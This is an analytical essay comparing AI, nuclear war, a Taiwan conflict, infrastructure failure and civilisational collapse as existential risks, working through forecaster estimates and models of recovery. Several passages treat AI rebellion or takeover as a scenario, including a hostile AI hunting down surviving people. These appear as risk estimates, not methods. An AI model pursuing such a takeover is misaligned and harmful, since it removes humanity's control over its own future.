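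AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was really preparing a national cloud-computing service. They could also miss a real advance, because better algorithms are harder to see than data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a capable model that had cost far less than its American rivals.

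Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and to escalate in small steps, so that a frightened government has options short of a major attack. They suggest that one trigger for sabotage could be a project that hands AI research entirely to AI systems. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

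Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack, but a public threat of sabotage could encourage rivals to hide their projects or strike first. Mazarr would rather have the United States and China make their infrastructure harder to damage and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. Mazarr's plan relies partly on his expectation that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If progress suddenly accelerated, the promises would be much harder to sustain.

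Countries have attacked each other's technology programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. These cases are weak evidence that a race for AI would lead to nuclear war, because Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China have them. Fear of sabotage might make some AI projects more cautious, but intense rivalry probably raises total risk because it makes war more likely and encourages developers to cut corners on safety.

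### Taiwan and the supply of chips

The AI race could also make a war over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, more likely. Chinese leaders might look for ways to slow the United States down if they thought it was close to a breakthrough, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Taiwan would be an obvious place to do this because it makes so many of the world's chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced ones, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). Taiwan as a whole accounts for nearly two thirds of all semiconductor output, according to the German broadcaster DW.

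Advanced chip production is moving out of Taiwan only slowly. TSMC's first plant in Arizona began commercial production in late 2024, but an economist cited in IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026) expects the United States to have less than 15% of the company's most advanced production by 2029. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that Taiwan's share of advanced chip production will fall to about 55% by 2030, according to SemiMedia. That forecast probably covers a broader class of chips than the 90% figure, so Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips won't necessarily fall from 90% to 55%.

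Even if it stayed conventional, a war would reduce economic output in the first year by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea, according to estimates published by Insurance Journal (2026). But most farms, power stations and factories worldwide would survive, so the world would be unlikely to lose its industry unless the war became nuclear.

A war that cut chip production would slow AI development, but most existing chips would keep working. Suppose the world's AI chips provide 100 units of computing power, and new chips would normally double the total each year. If a war cut production to 10 units a year and 5% of chips failed annually, the world would have about 114 units after three years instead of 800.

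*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a rough idea of the delay by modelling how the length of software tasks that AI can complete depends on computing power and better algorithms. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, it estimates that slower growth in computing power would delay AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by four years, from 2029 to 2033. Both dates may be too late, because the model starts from a trend in which task length doubled every seven months, while METR reported in January 2026 that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The paper also models a slowdown in spending, whereas a war would cut off supply suddenly. Losing Taiwan's chip plants could plausibly delay advanced AI by several years, but nobody has a reliable estimate.

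China would not necessarily gain from invading Taiwan. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China would struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's staff or replace their skills. Chinese chip plants would probably suffer less disruption than Taiwan's, but they are not yet very competitive, and the United States might keep its lead in computing power. An invasion would therefore be a poor way to win the AI race, though it might still appeal to leaders who mainly wanted to stop someone else from winning.

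If a war delayed AI development, safety researchers could use the time to study existing systems. But the war could also lead governments to militarize AI research and keep it secret, and it might draw in the United States and turn nuclear. Overall, such a war seems more likely to raise total risk than to lower it. A short blockade that ended peacefully could lower total risk, though the delay would be much shorter.

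### Failures in power, finance and nuclear warning

AI could damage essential systems through accident or misuse, without rebelling. Automated trading has already caused brief financial failures. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped to stop the fall, and shares then recovered most of their losses. A power failure that damaged equipment could take much longer to repair.

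Mazarr expects AI to cause a growing series of serious but separate incidents, including attacks on infrastructure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a more dangerous possibility, in which repeated disruptions weaken society's ability to respond until several systems fail together. Whether failures accumulate in this way would depend heavily on how quickly they are repaired. If each took three months to fix, engineers facing one a year would usually finish long before the next, but engineers facing one a month would be dealing with about three at a time.

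False alarms in nuclear warning systems are also well documented. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. AI might help officers recognise such errors, or it might produce more convincing false alarms and leave people less time to check them.

*By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) reports that RAND researchers considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and were more concerned that AI would encourage people to take terrible risks. For instance, if a government believed that a rival's AI could find its hidden missiles, it might fire them early in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if the belief were wrong. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision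 to use nuclear weapons, but a human can still base that decision on bad information from a machine.

There is good evidence that automated systems fail and that warning systems raise false alarms. The claim that an AI failure would cause a nuclear war or a lasting loss of industry is an inference, and people have caught failures and false alarms before. AI can also help engineers find faults and block attacks. It probably raises total risk where operators adopt it faster than they test it, and could lower risk where they use it mainly as a second check.

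### A collapse before advanced AI

A worldwide loss of industry would almost certainly stop AI development for as long as it lasted, because nobody could train large models without reliable electricity or new chips. Some people might hope this would give humanity more time to make AI safe.

But more time may not help if people learn nothing from it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast AI laboratories should proceed, finds that if computing power is not growing, a pause in which people learn nothing only prolongs exposure to danger. If computing power grows during the pause, the laboratory passes through later stages faster, which can reduce exposure by more than the pause added. The AI Futures Project, however, warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

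Unlike these deliberate pauses, a collapse would leave computers to decay, so laboratories could not resume with a large stock of chips, and few AI systems would be running in the meantime. But survivors would be busy growing food and rebuilding, and alignment researchers would have no advanced systems to study. Books and papers might preserve today's warnings about AI, which could help a later society start more carefully. But that society might also be less trusting and cooperative than today's, and so more likely to race to build AI.

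The chance of recovery matters as much as the effect on AI risk. Suppose that without a collapse, advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a collapse would halve this to 5% if industry returned. If there were a 20% chance that industry never returned, the chance of permanent loss after a collapse would be 20% + 80% × 5%, or 24%. If industry were 98% certain to return, the total would be 6.9%. If the new society were also more distrustful, and its AI risk were 15%, the total would rise to 16.7%.

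A collapse could in principle reduce the risk of permanent loss, but only if recovery were very likely and the later society handled AI better than ours would. There is little evidence for either condition. This argument also leaves out the billions of people who might die in the collapse.

### Why the separate risks don't add up

Adding separate estimates of AI risk and nuclear risk can count the same catastrophe twice. Suppose a race for AI has a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers. A researcher who studies AI might include that 1% in a total AI risk of 6%, while a researcher who studies nuclear war includes it in a total nuclear risk of 3%. Their figures add up to 9%, but the real total is 8% if nothing else overlaps.

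Published estimates can overlap in this way too. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a rough guess of 0.05% to 2% for the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century. Ord's figure of about a tenth of total existential risk covers all the risk that ruling out war between great powers would remove, including the risk from later disasters that war makes more likely. Adding the two would count some of the direct risk twice.

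As Ord points out, his estimates for different risk factors need not add up to the total risk. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and requires both a war and a reckless AI project, preventing either one would remove the whole 1%. Adding the two effects gives 2%, although preventing both would remove only 1%.

Adding separate estimates can also understate the total risk. Suppose the war in the earlier example, which has a 10% chance of happening, would have a 1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe, for a direct risk of 0.1%. If AI researchers estimate a 10% risk from AI in peacetime, adding the two gives 10.1%. But if the war would raise the AI risk to 15%, the true total is about 10.6%. The sum leaves out most of the danger from war because one estimate covers only the war's direct effects and the other assumes peace.

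Analysts can avoid both errors by estimating the chance of whole sequences, such as a war followed by recovery and then an AI takeover. If the sequences don't overlap, analysts can add their probabilities without double-counting a permanent loss that had several causes.

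## What probabilities have forecasters given to disaster and to permanent loss?

To estimate the chance of a sequence such as a war followed by recovery and then an AI takeover, analysts need a probability for each step. There are no past cases to calculate these from, so researchers ask people for their judgement. The published answers are easy to confuse because some are for a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity, while others are for extinction or another permanent loss.

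### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated only the chance of permanent loss. For the hundred years from 2020, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. The AI estimate is more than half of his total of 1 in 6 for all causes.

Ord's nuclear figure is low largely because he expects survivors to recover. He expects New Zealand and south-eastern Australia to escape the worst of a war, and he finds it hard to see why they would not keep most of their technology and institutions. For example, if a full-scale war had a 5% chance of happening and a 2% chance of then ruining humanity's prospects for good, the overall risk of permanent ruin from such a war would be 1 in 1,000.

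He explained the AI figure in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about an 80% chance that humanity would stay in charge of its future if they did. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives a 10% chance of losing control. On these numbers, superhuman AI is ten times as likely as the illustrative war, and ten times as likely to cause permanent loss if it happens.

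Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous. He says the figures would be substantially higher if they didn't allow for the precautions he expects people to take. In a 2024 lecture he argued that the danger from nuclear war had grown since he wrote the book, but he gave no new numbers.

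### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected estimates from many more people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), it ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources of risk, and 89 "superforecasters". The superforecasters had records of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events a year or so ahead.

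Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams from their own group, joined teams that mixed experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years. They could not score the long-range forecasts this way because some ran to 2100, so for some of those they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

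The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts. Its last column gives the chance of extinction divided by the chance of catastrophe.

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
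|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. This is because they expected humanity to survive nearly every nuclear war but thought survival was less likely in an AI catastrophe. Experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause either outcome, by a much wider margin for extinction.

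In the table, experts gave extinction seven or eight times the probability that superforecasters did, whether the cause was nuclear weapons or AI. For nuclear weapons, most of that gap comes from how likely a catastrophe would be to kill everyone. Experts put that chance almost four times as high as superforecasters did, while they thought a nuclear catastrophe only twice as likely to happen. The groups' disagreement about AI is mostly over how likely a catastrophe is. Experts thought one nearly six times as likely, but only 1.4 times as likely to kill everyone if it happened.

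These divisions are rough, because the forecaster with the median estimate for catastrophe may not be the one with the median estimate for extinction. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.1% and 4%. Dividing the median for extinction (0.9%) by the median for catastrophe (10%) gives 9%, but the forecasters' own ratios are 90%, 1% and 20%, with a median of 20%. There were also few experts on each subject, so replacing one or two of them could have moved a median noticeably.

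Extinction is also only one kind of permanent loss. If AI systems took control for good and left eight billion people alive, that would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the organisers' definitions. A nuclear war that ended industry forever would count as a catastrophe, but not as extinction unless almost everyone died. The ratios therefore probably understate how often each event would cause permanent loss, and the understatement could be large for AI. There is a small error in the other direction, because Rodriguez's work suggests that 5,000 survivors could sometimes repopulate the Earth.

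The AI questions covered any disaster in which AI played an essential part, such as terrorists using AI to design a disease. The 3% estimate therefore covers more than an AI rebellion.

### Surveys since the tournament

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. That question is closer to what matters for the long run than one about extinction alone. It is also closer to what Carlsmith was estimating when he first reached 5% by multiplying the probabilities of his premises.

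A 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study of why people disagree about AI also used a broad definition, which covered extinction and any collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics discussed the question for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe falls in population or well-being, so part of their dispute was evidently about timing.

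In another study from 2024, the institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the superforecasters' 1% would grow to about 3.7% over 78 years, the length of the period from 2022 to 2100. Yet the superforecasters of 2022 had given 4% to a disaster with at least 80 times as many deaths. Different people took part and the yearly risk could change, but the two forecasts are too inconsistent for both to be precise.

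In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which is far smaller than a global catastrophe. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but in tests that the institute helped to arrange, an OpenAI model seemed to have reached it by April 2025.

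The institute has since surveyed a standing panel of experts about the pace of AI. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. These forecasts help estimate when the danger could arise, but they don't measure how likely people are to keep control once AGI arrives.

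### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026, a commission that the medical journal *The Lancet* had set up in 2022 published a comparison of 17 threats to health this century, including smoking, air pollution, nuclear war and AI. The commissioners judged that only two of the 17, malicious AI and nuclear conflict followed by famine, could cause extinction by 2100 (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*).

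The commissioners included AI rebellion under "malicious AI", though the term suggests human misuse. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage on loss of control, in which AI systems develop their own goals that lead them to disempower or eliminate people.

The commission compared threats in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, it calculated the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario from 2025 to 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. This was meant to show how much harm policy could still prevent. For scale, one billion DALYs is about twice the harm from COVID-19.

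CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* gives a figure of about 10.4 billion for malicious AI. Dockrill reports 23.1 billion for obesity, poor diet and inactivity combined. CNN describes the burdens of AI and obesity as about the same, possibly because it counts obesity more narrowly. Doctors have a lot of data on obesity, but the AI figure is theoretical because there has never been a global AI disaster.

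A remote danger can rival an everyday one on this scale. For example, if everyone died in 2060, when the population was ten billion, the world would lose 400 billion years of life before 2100. A 3% chance of this would be an expected loss of 12 billion years, and a 0.4% chance would be 1.6 billion. The commission reached its figure differently, but the example shows how strongly such a total depends on a small probability.

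The example also shows that the measure leaves out everything after 2100 and any harm other than lost years of life. If 90% of people died in 2060 and the rest survived, the loss by 2100 would be about 360 billion years of life, nine tenths of the loss from extinction. That figure would be the same whether the survivors rebuilt everything by 2200 or died out in 2110. Parfit's two wars would score almost the same. A catastrophe in 2095 would count as minor because only five years would remain to lose, and a permanent AI government that kept people healthy would count as no loss.

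The commission had good reasons to stop at 2100, since health ministers can act on a forecast of that length and DALYs would be hard to calculate for people a million years from now. But its figures are of little use for judging humanity's long-term course. The separate judgement about which threats could cause extinction is more useful for that purpose.

That judgement is not new evidence either. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that the commission took its extinction odds from the 2022 tournament. The 0.4% and 3% it gives for AI are the superforecaster and expert medians in the table above, with the first rounded, so the tournament and the commission count as a single source for these odds.

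### Why supply-chain collapse is seldom listed

The commission's list of 17 threats does not include supply-chain collapse, and neither Ord nor the tournament's organisers gave a separate figure for it. The Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) announced *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, which covers climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and asteroids.

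The main reason is that forecasters usually sort disasters by their first cause. If a nuclear war stops the grain trade and a billion people starve, they count the deaths under nuclear war. The Lancet commissioners, for example, treated failing food systems as part of a nuclear famine, and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks as a way to misuse AI. A separate entry for supply chains would count many of the same deaths again. But without one, forecasters can miss causes that have no entry either, such as a solar storm that ruins transformers on several continents.

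Supply-chain collapse is also hard to turn into a forecasting question. Organisers can ask whether a tenth of humanity will die, but for a collapse they would have to specify how much industry must stop, in how many countries and for how long. Few people study the subject, so a panel of experts would be hard to assemble. Threats that are hard to measure are easily left off lists of risks, however serious they are. Dockrill reports that the Lancet commissioners left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, because it was too early to quantify the danger.

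In 2021, David Denkenberger and colleagues attempted an estimate for the loss of industry. They drew partly on a poll at a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. That is thin evidence, but the lack of an estimate doesn't mean the risk is zero.

### How far to trust the numbers

The Lancet commissioners counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams. If each close call had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all 21 without a war was 81%. At 3% each, it was 53%, and at 10% it was 11%. The record is evidence against very high risks per close call, but it can't distinguish between 1% and 3%. It also doesn't show whether survivors of a large war would recover.

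Later events will do little to show who was right about extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity died out. Superforecasters in effect gave a 99.6% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100, and experts gave 97%, so that outcome would barely favour the superforecasters.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked shorter-term forecasts against what had happened and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. Across four questions on AI performance, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

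This is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' predictions about the speed of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence that the experts are right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict that AI will solve hard mathematics and still misjudge whether people will keep it under control. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

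The experts may also be an unusual sample, because people who already fear extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it. About 42% of the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters may have the opposite bias. On their usual questions, they score well by assuming that little will change, and this habit could mislead them about a technology with no precedent.

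Four months of argument and financial incentives did not bring the groups to agreement. The organisers noticed that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They suggest this happened because people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. These participants may instead have expected dangerous AI to arrive late, which would make their forecasts consistent.

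The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped organise the tournament, has described an experiment in which members of the public who gave a percentage put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 5%. Others gave odds after seeing the probabilities of rare events such as death by lightning, and their median was about 1 in 15 million. Wording also affected the answers of AI researchers in Grace's survey. When some were asked about extinction or disempowerment because people could not control AI, their median was 10%. The median was only 5% for the broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI of any kind, which must be at least as likely.

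Individual statements from the industry are even harder to compare. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes people would recover from. Both know the technology well, but neither figure comes with a method outsiders could check.

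All these estimates could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten. Comparisons within one group are somewhat safer, because a forecaster who is too gloomy about everything will exaggerate the risks of both nuclear war and AI. Experts and superforecasters disagreed about almost every number, but both thought that an AI catastrophe was several times as likely as a nuclear one to leave no survivors. A hostile AI system could keep looking for the people it had missed, which supports their view. But both groups had read much the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

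## How does the chance of recovery change a risk model's ranking?

Anyone who ranks catastrophes by their long-run effects has to estimate what would follow each one, as well as how likely it is. Two analysts can agree that a nuclear catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening this century and still disagree twentyfold about how much it matters for the distant future. One may expect survivors to regain almost all of humanity's long-term potential, while the other expects them to lose nearly half of it.

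### Probability times conditional loss

Let *F* be the value of the long future if a given catastrophe doesn't happen, *P* the probability that it does, and *L* its conditional loss, the expected share of *F* that it would destroy. The future is worth *F* with probability 1 − *P*, and (1 − *L*)*F* with probability *P*. Its expected value is

(1 − *P*)*F* + *P*(1 − *L*)*F* = *F* − *PLF*

The possibility of the catastrophe thus costs *P* × *L* × *F*. Because *F* is the same whichever catastrophe we consider, it drops out of a comparison between them:

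weight = probability of the event × conditional loss

The table applies this formula to three catastrophes, using illustrative inputs. Only the conditional losses of the first two change, from 0.02 to 0.4.

| | Chance per century | Weight if survivors nearly always recover fully | Weight if they often don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 5% | 5% × 0.02 = 0.1% | 5% × 0.4 = 2% |
| Supply-chain collapse | 1% | 1% × 0.02 = 0.02% | 1% × 0.4 = 0.4% |
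| AI rebellion | 5% | 5% × 0.5 = 2.5% | 5% × 0.5 = 2.5% |

AI outweighs nuclear war 25 to 1 in the first case and only 1.25 to 1 in the second, although the probability of each catastrophe is the same in both. If the conditional loss of a nuclear catastrophe were above 0.5, nuclear war would rank first. Supply-chain collapse could not overtake AI on these numbers, because its weight would be only 1% even if it always destroyed the whole future.

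The probability and the conditional loss must refer to the same event. The conditional loss of 0.5 for an AI rebellion could mean that half of all rebellions fail harmlessly and the other half end in a takeover that destroys everything of value. An analyst could instead start from the takeover, with a 2.5% chance and a conditional loss of 1, and get the same weight. Multiplying the 5% chance of a rebellion by the total loss from a takeover would double that weight.

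The same mistake is easy to make with nuclear war. Studies of recovery usually examine what survivors would do after industry has stopped everywhere, but many nuclear wars that killed hundreds of millions of people would leave industry running on several continents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that an estimate of recovery after a collapse must state that condition. Suppose one nuclear catastrophe in five ended industry worldwide, such a collapse had a conditional loss of 0.4, and the other four did no lasting harm. The conditional loss of a nuclear catastrophe would then be 0.08, and its weight would be 0.4% rather than 2%.

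### Beckstead's two levels

Beckstead used the same reasoning in his GiveWell essay to compare two kinds of event. A "Level 1" event is a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a "Level 2" event ends in human extinction. He avoided the usual terms, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", because people use them inconsistently and because he wanted to ask whether Level 1 events might be existential.

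Beckstead argued for working on both Level 1 and Level 2 events, rather than almost entirely on Level 2. For nearly every danger he knew of, he thought a Level 1 event was much more likely. A pandemic, for example, is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people (Level 1) than to kill everyone (Level 2). Because he also doubted that recovery was assured, he guessed that the two levels posed total risks "in the same rough ballpark", with AI as a possible exception.

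He didn't attach numbers to this guess, but we can work out what it requires. If Level 1 events are *n* times as likely as extinction, the two carry equal weight when a Level 1 event has a conditional loss of 1/*n*. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe that left survivors was about 53 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, and the experts thought it was about 14 times as likely. The conditional loss would therefore have to be about 2% using the superforecasters' ratio, or 7% using the experts'. For AI, the ratios were about 5 and 3, so it would have to be about 20% or 33%.

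These thresholds are rough, but they make Beckstead's conclusion plausible for nuclear war, because a person would have to be quite confident that humanity would recover to put the conditional loss below 2%. The thresholds also help explain why he made an exception for AI, where he thought extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe.

Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment on the essay that human extinction is the wrong thing to measure for AI, because a civilisation of AI systems would probably remain. The conditional loss could therefore be below 1 if AI caused human extinction, and close to 1 if AI took over without killing anyone.

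Shulman also distinguished the total size of a risk from the good that extra work on it would do. He argued that institutions mostly give Level 2 events no special priority, so there may be neglected opportunities to reduce them. Beckstead replied that Level 1 events seemed about as neglected. For example, few people were working on the risk of losing control over advanced AI or the risk of governments using it to oppress people.

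This distinction can reverse spending priorities. A project that removed a tenth of a danger with a weight of 0.1% would save 0.01% of the future's expected value. A project of the same cost that removed a thousandth of a danger with a weight of 2.5% would save a quarter as much. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared spending this way in *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, and calculated a 50% to 88% probability that spending an average of $40 million on planning for a loss of industry would be more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety. That result is compatible with AI being a much larger danger, because the first plans for a neglected disaster can be cheap and useful.

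### Arepo's model of repeated collapse

Beckstead treated how much would be lost if a Level 1 event occurred as highly uncertain. Arepo tries to calculate it.

Arepo argues that most writers on collapse stop too early, at the point where survivors have rebuilt industry. A rebuilt society would again have weapons that could destroy it, and would have to get through a time of perils of its own. Arepo calls the eventual goal "flourishing", meaning that humanity settles other stars and survives there for much of the time that the universe remains habitable. The chance of reaching it after a catastrophe is

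chance of recovery × chance of flourishing after recovery

where "recovery" means regaining technology up to the level at which a society can destroy itself. Arepo then measures a catastrophe by the proportion of humanity's chance of flourishing that it removes. This is the conditional loss, provided that flourishing is all that counts and every flourishing future is equally good.

The chance of getting through a time of perils without a collapse is

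chance of success = (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>

where *r* is the yearly risk of a collapse and *N* is the number of years left. Each collapse multiplies the length of the next time of perils by a "friction" factor. A friction of 4 means that a society with poorer ores and less fuel would take four times as long to get through.

In Arepo's most optimistic case, *r* is 0.1% and the period lasts 120 years. It began with the first nuclear bombs in 1945, so about 40 years remain. The chance of success now is 0.999<sup>40</sup>, or 96%. After a collapse with a friction of 4, the next society would face 480 years of danger and have a 62% chance of success. With a friction of 16, it would face 1,920 years and have a 15% chance.

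| Yearly risk of collapse | Now, with 40 years left | After a collapse, friction 1.4 (170 years) | Friction 4 (480 years) | Friction 16 (1,920 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 6% | 0.04% | practically 0 |

These figures follow from the formula. Arepo's own table has 87% in place of 89%, apparently by a slip.

In the top row, a collapse with a friction of 4 reduces the chance of success from 96% to 62%, a conditional loss of 1 − 62/96, or about 0.35. With a friction of 16, the loss is about 0.84. Both figures assume that survivors are certain to rebuild. If the chance of recovery were 90%, the losses would rise to about 0.42 and 0.86.

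So a person could be as confident of recovery as MacAskill and still think that a collapse would destroy a third of humanity's prospects. If every nuclear catastrophe in the earlier example led to such a collapse, the weight of nuclear catastrophe would be 1.75% with a friction of 4 and 4.2% with a friction of 16. AI's weight was 2.5%, so nuclear catastrophe would rank below AI with the lower friction factor and above it with the higher one.

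Survivors would have to start the time of perils again, which accounts for some of this loss regardless of resources. Friction therefore multiplies the full 120 years, not just the 40 that remain. Even with a friction of 1, survivors would face 120 years of danger and have an 89% chance of success.

### Where the inputs come from

Arepo's two lower values of *r* are sums of published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, one using the more optimistic estimates and the other the more pessimistic. The highest value comes from the record of narrow escapes. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. In the same crisis, one of three officers on a Soviet submarine refused to approve a nuclear launch. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov correctly judged an alarm to be false. Arepo assigns odds to each event and gets a 35% chance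 of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years, or a risk of 1.3% a year. Arepo raises this to 1.6% to allow for other close calls and other weapons.

That figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it counts every nuclear war as a collapse of civilisation. A war that began with one submarine might have stopped after a few detonations.

The length of the period is even less certain. Arepo gets 120 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long it would take to establish a colony on Mars. A value of 155 years comes from forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus about a self-sustaining Mars colony. The longest value, 360 years, comes from the two most conservative answers in a poll of five effective altruists. With a 360-year period and a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of success is 76% now and 24% after a collapse with a friction of 4, so the conditional loss is about two thirds instead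 of a third.

A Mars colony is also far less than a civilisation spread among the stars. Arepo expects such a colony to provide substantial protection against at least nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It might protect much less against a hostile AI system, which could attack both Earth and Mars.

Friction is the least certain input. Arepo chose the values mainly for easy comparison, guided partly by how much usable energy different sources return for the energy spent obtaining them. Arepo suggests that with a friction of 1.4, later societies might rely on nuclear power or get a lot of help from wreckage. With a friction of 4, only a handful of fossil resources might be accessible. A friction of 16 might mean relying mostly on solar energy without efficiency gains. Arepo considers it extremely hard to estimate friction even to within a factor of ten or more, and the evidence on fuel and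 scrap metal is too thin to narrow the range much.

### Doubts about the model

The figures of 62% and 15% cover only the next attempt. If that society also collapsed, its survivors might rebuild and try again. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, a friction of 4 and certain recovery every time, the chance of eventual success after a first collapse is about 67%. Allowing for later attempts raises today's chance slightly, to about 99%, and the conditional loss falls from 0.35 to 0.32. With a friction of 16, the loss hardly changes, because a third society would have almost no chance. But with a friction of 1, the loss falls to zero, because humanity would always recover, never find the task harder, and eventually succeed.

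A more serious problem is that the model assumes the same risk of collapse every year, however slowly a society develops. Slower progress would mean more years in which a war could start, but also fewer new weapons each year. If the danger came from each new stage of technology rather than from each passing year, a friction of 4 would spread the same total risk over four times as many years, and the yearly risk would fall from 0.1% to 0.025%. The chance of getting through 480 years would then be 89%, the same as with no friction, and the conditional loss would be less than 0.1.

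The truth probably lies between these assumptions. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous every year it exists, whether or not anyone invents anything. The risk from building the first superintelligent AI may depend much more on how people build it than on how long they take.

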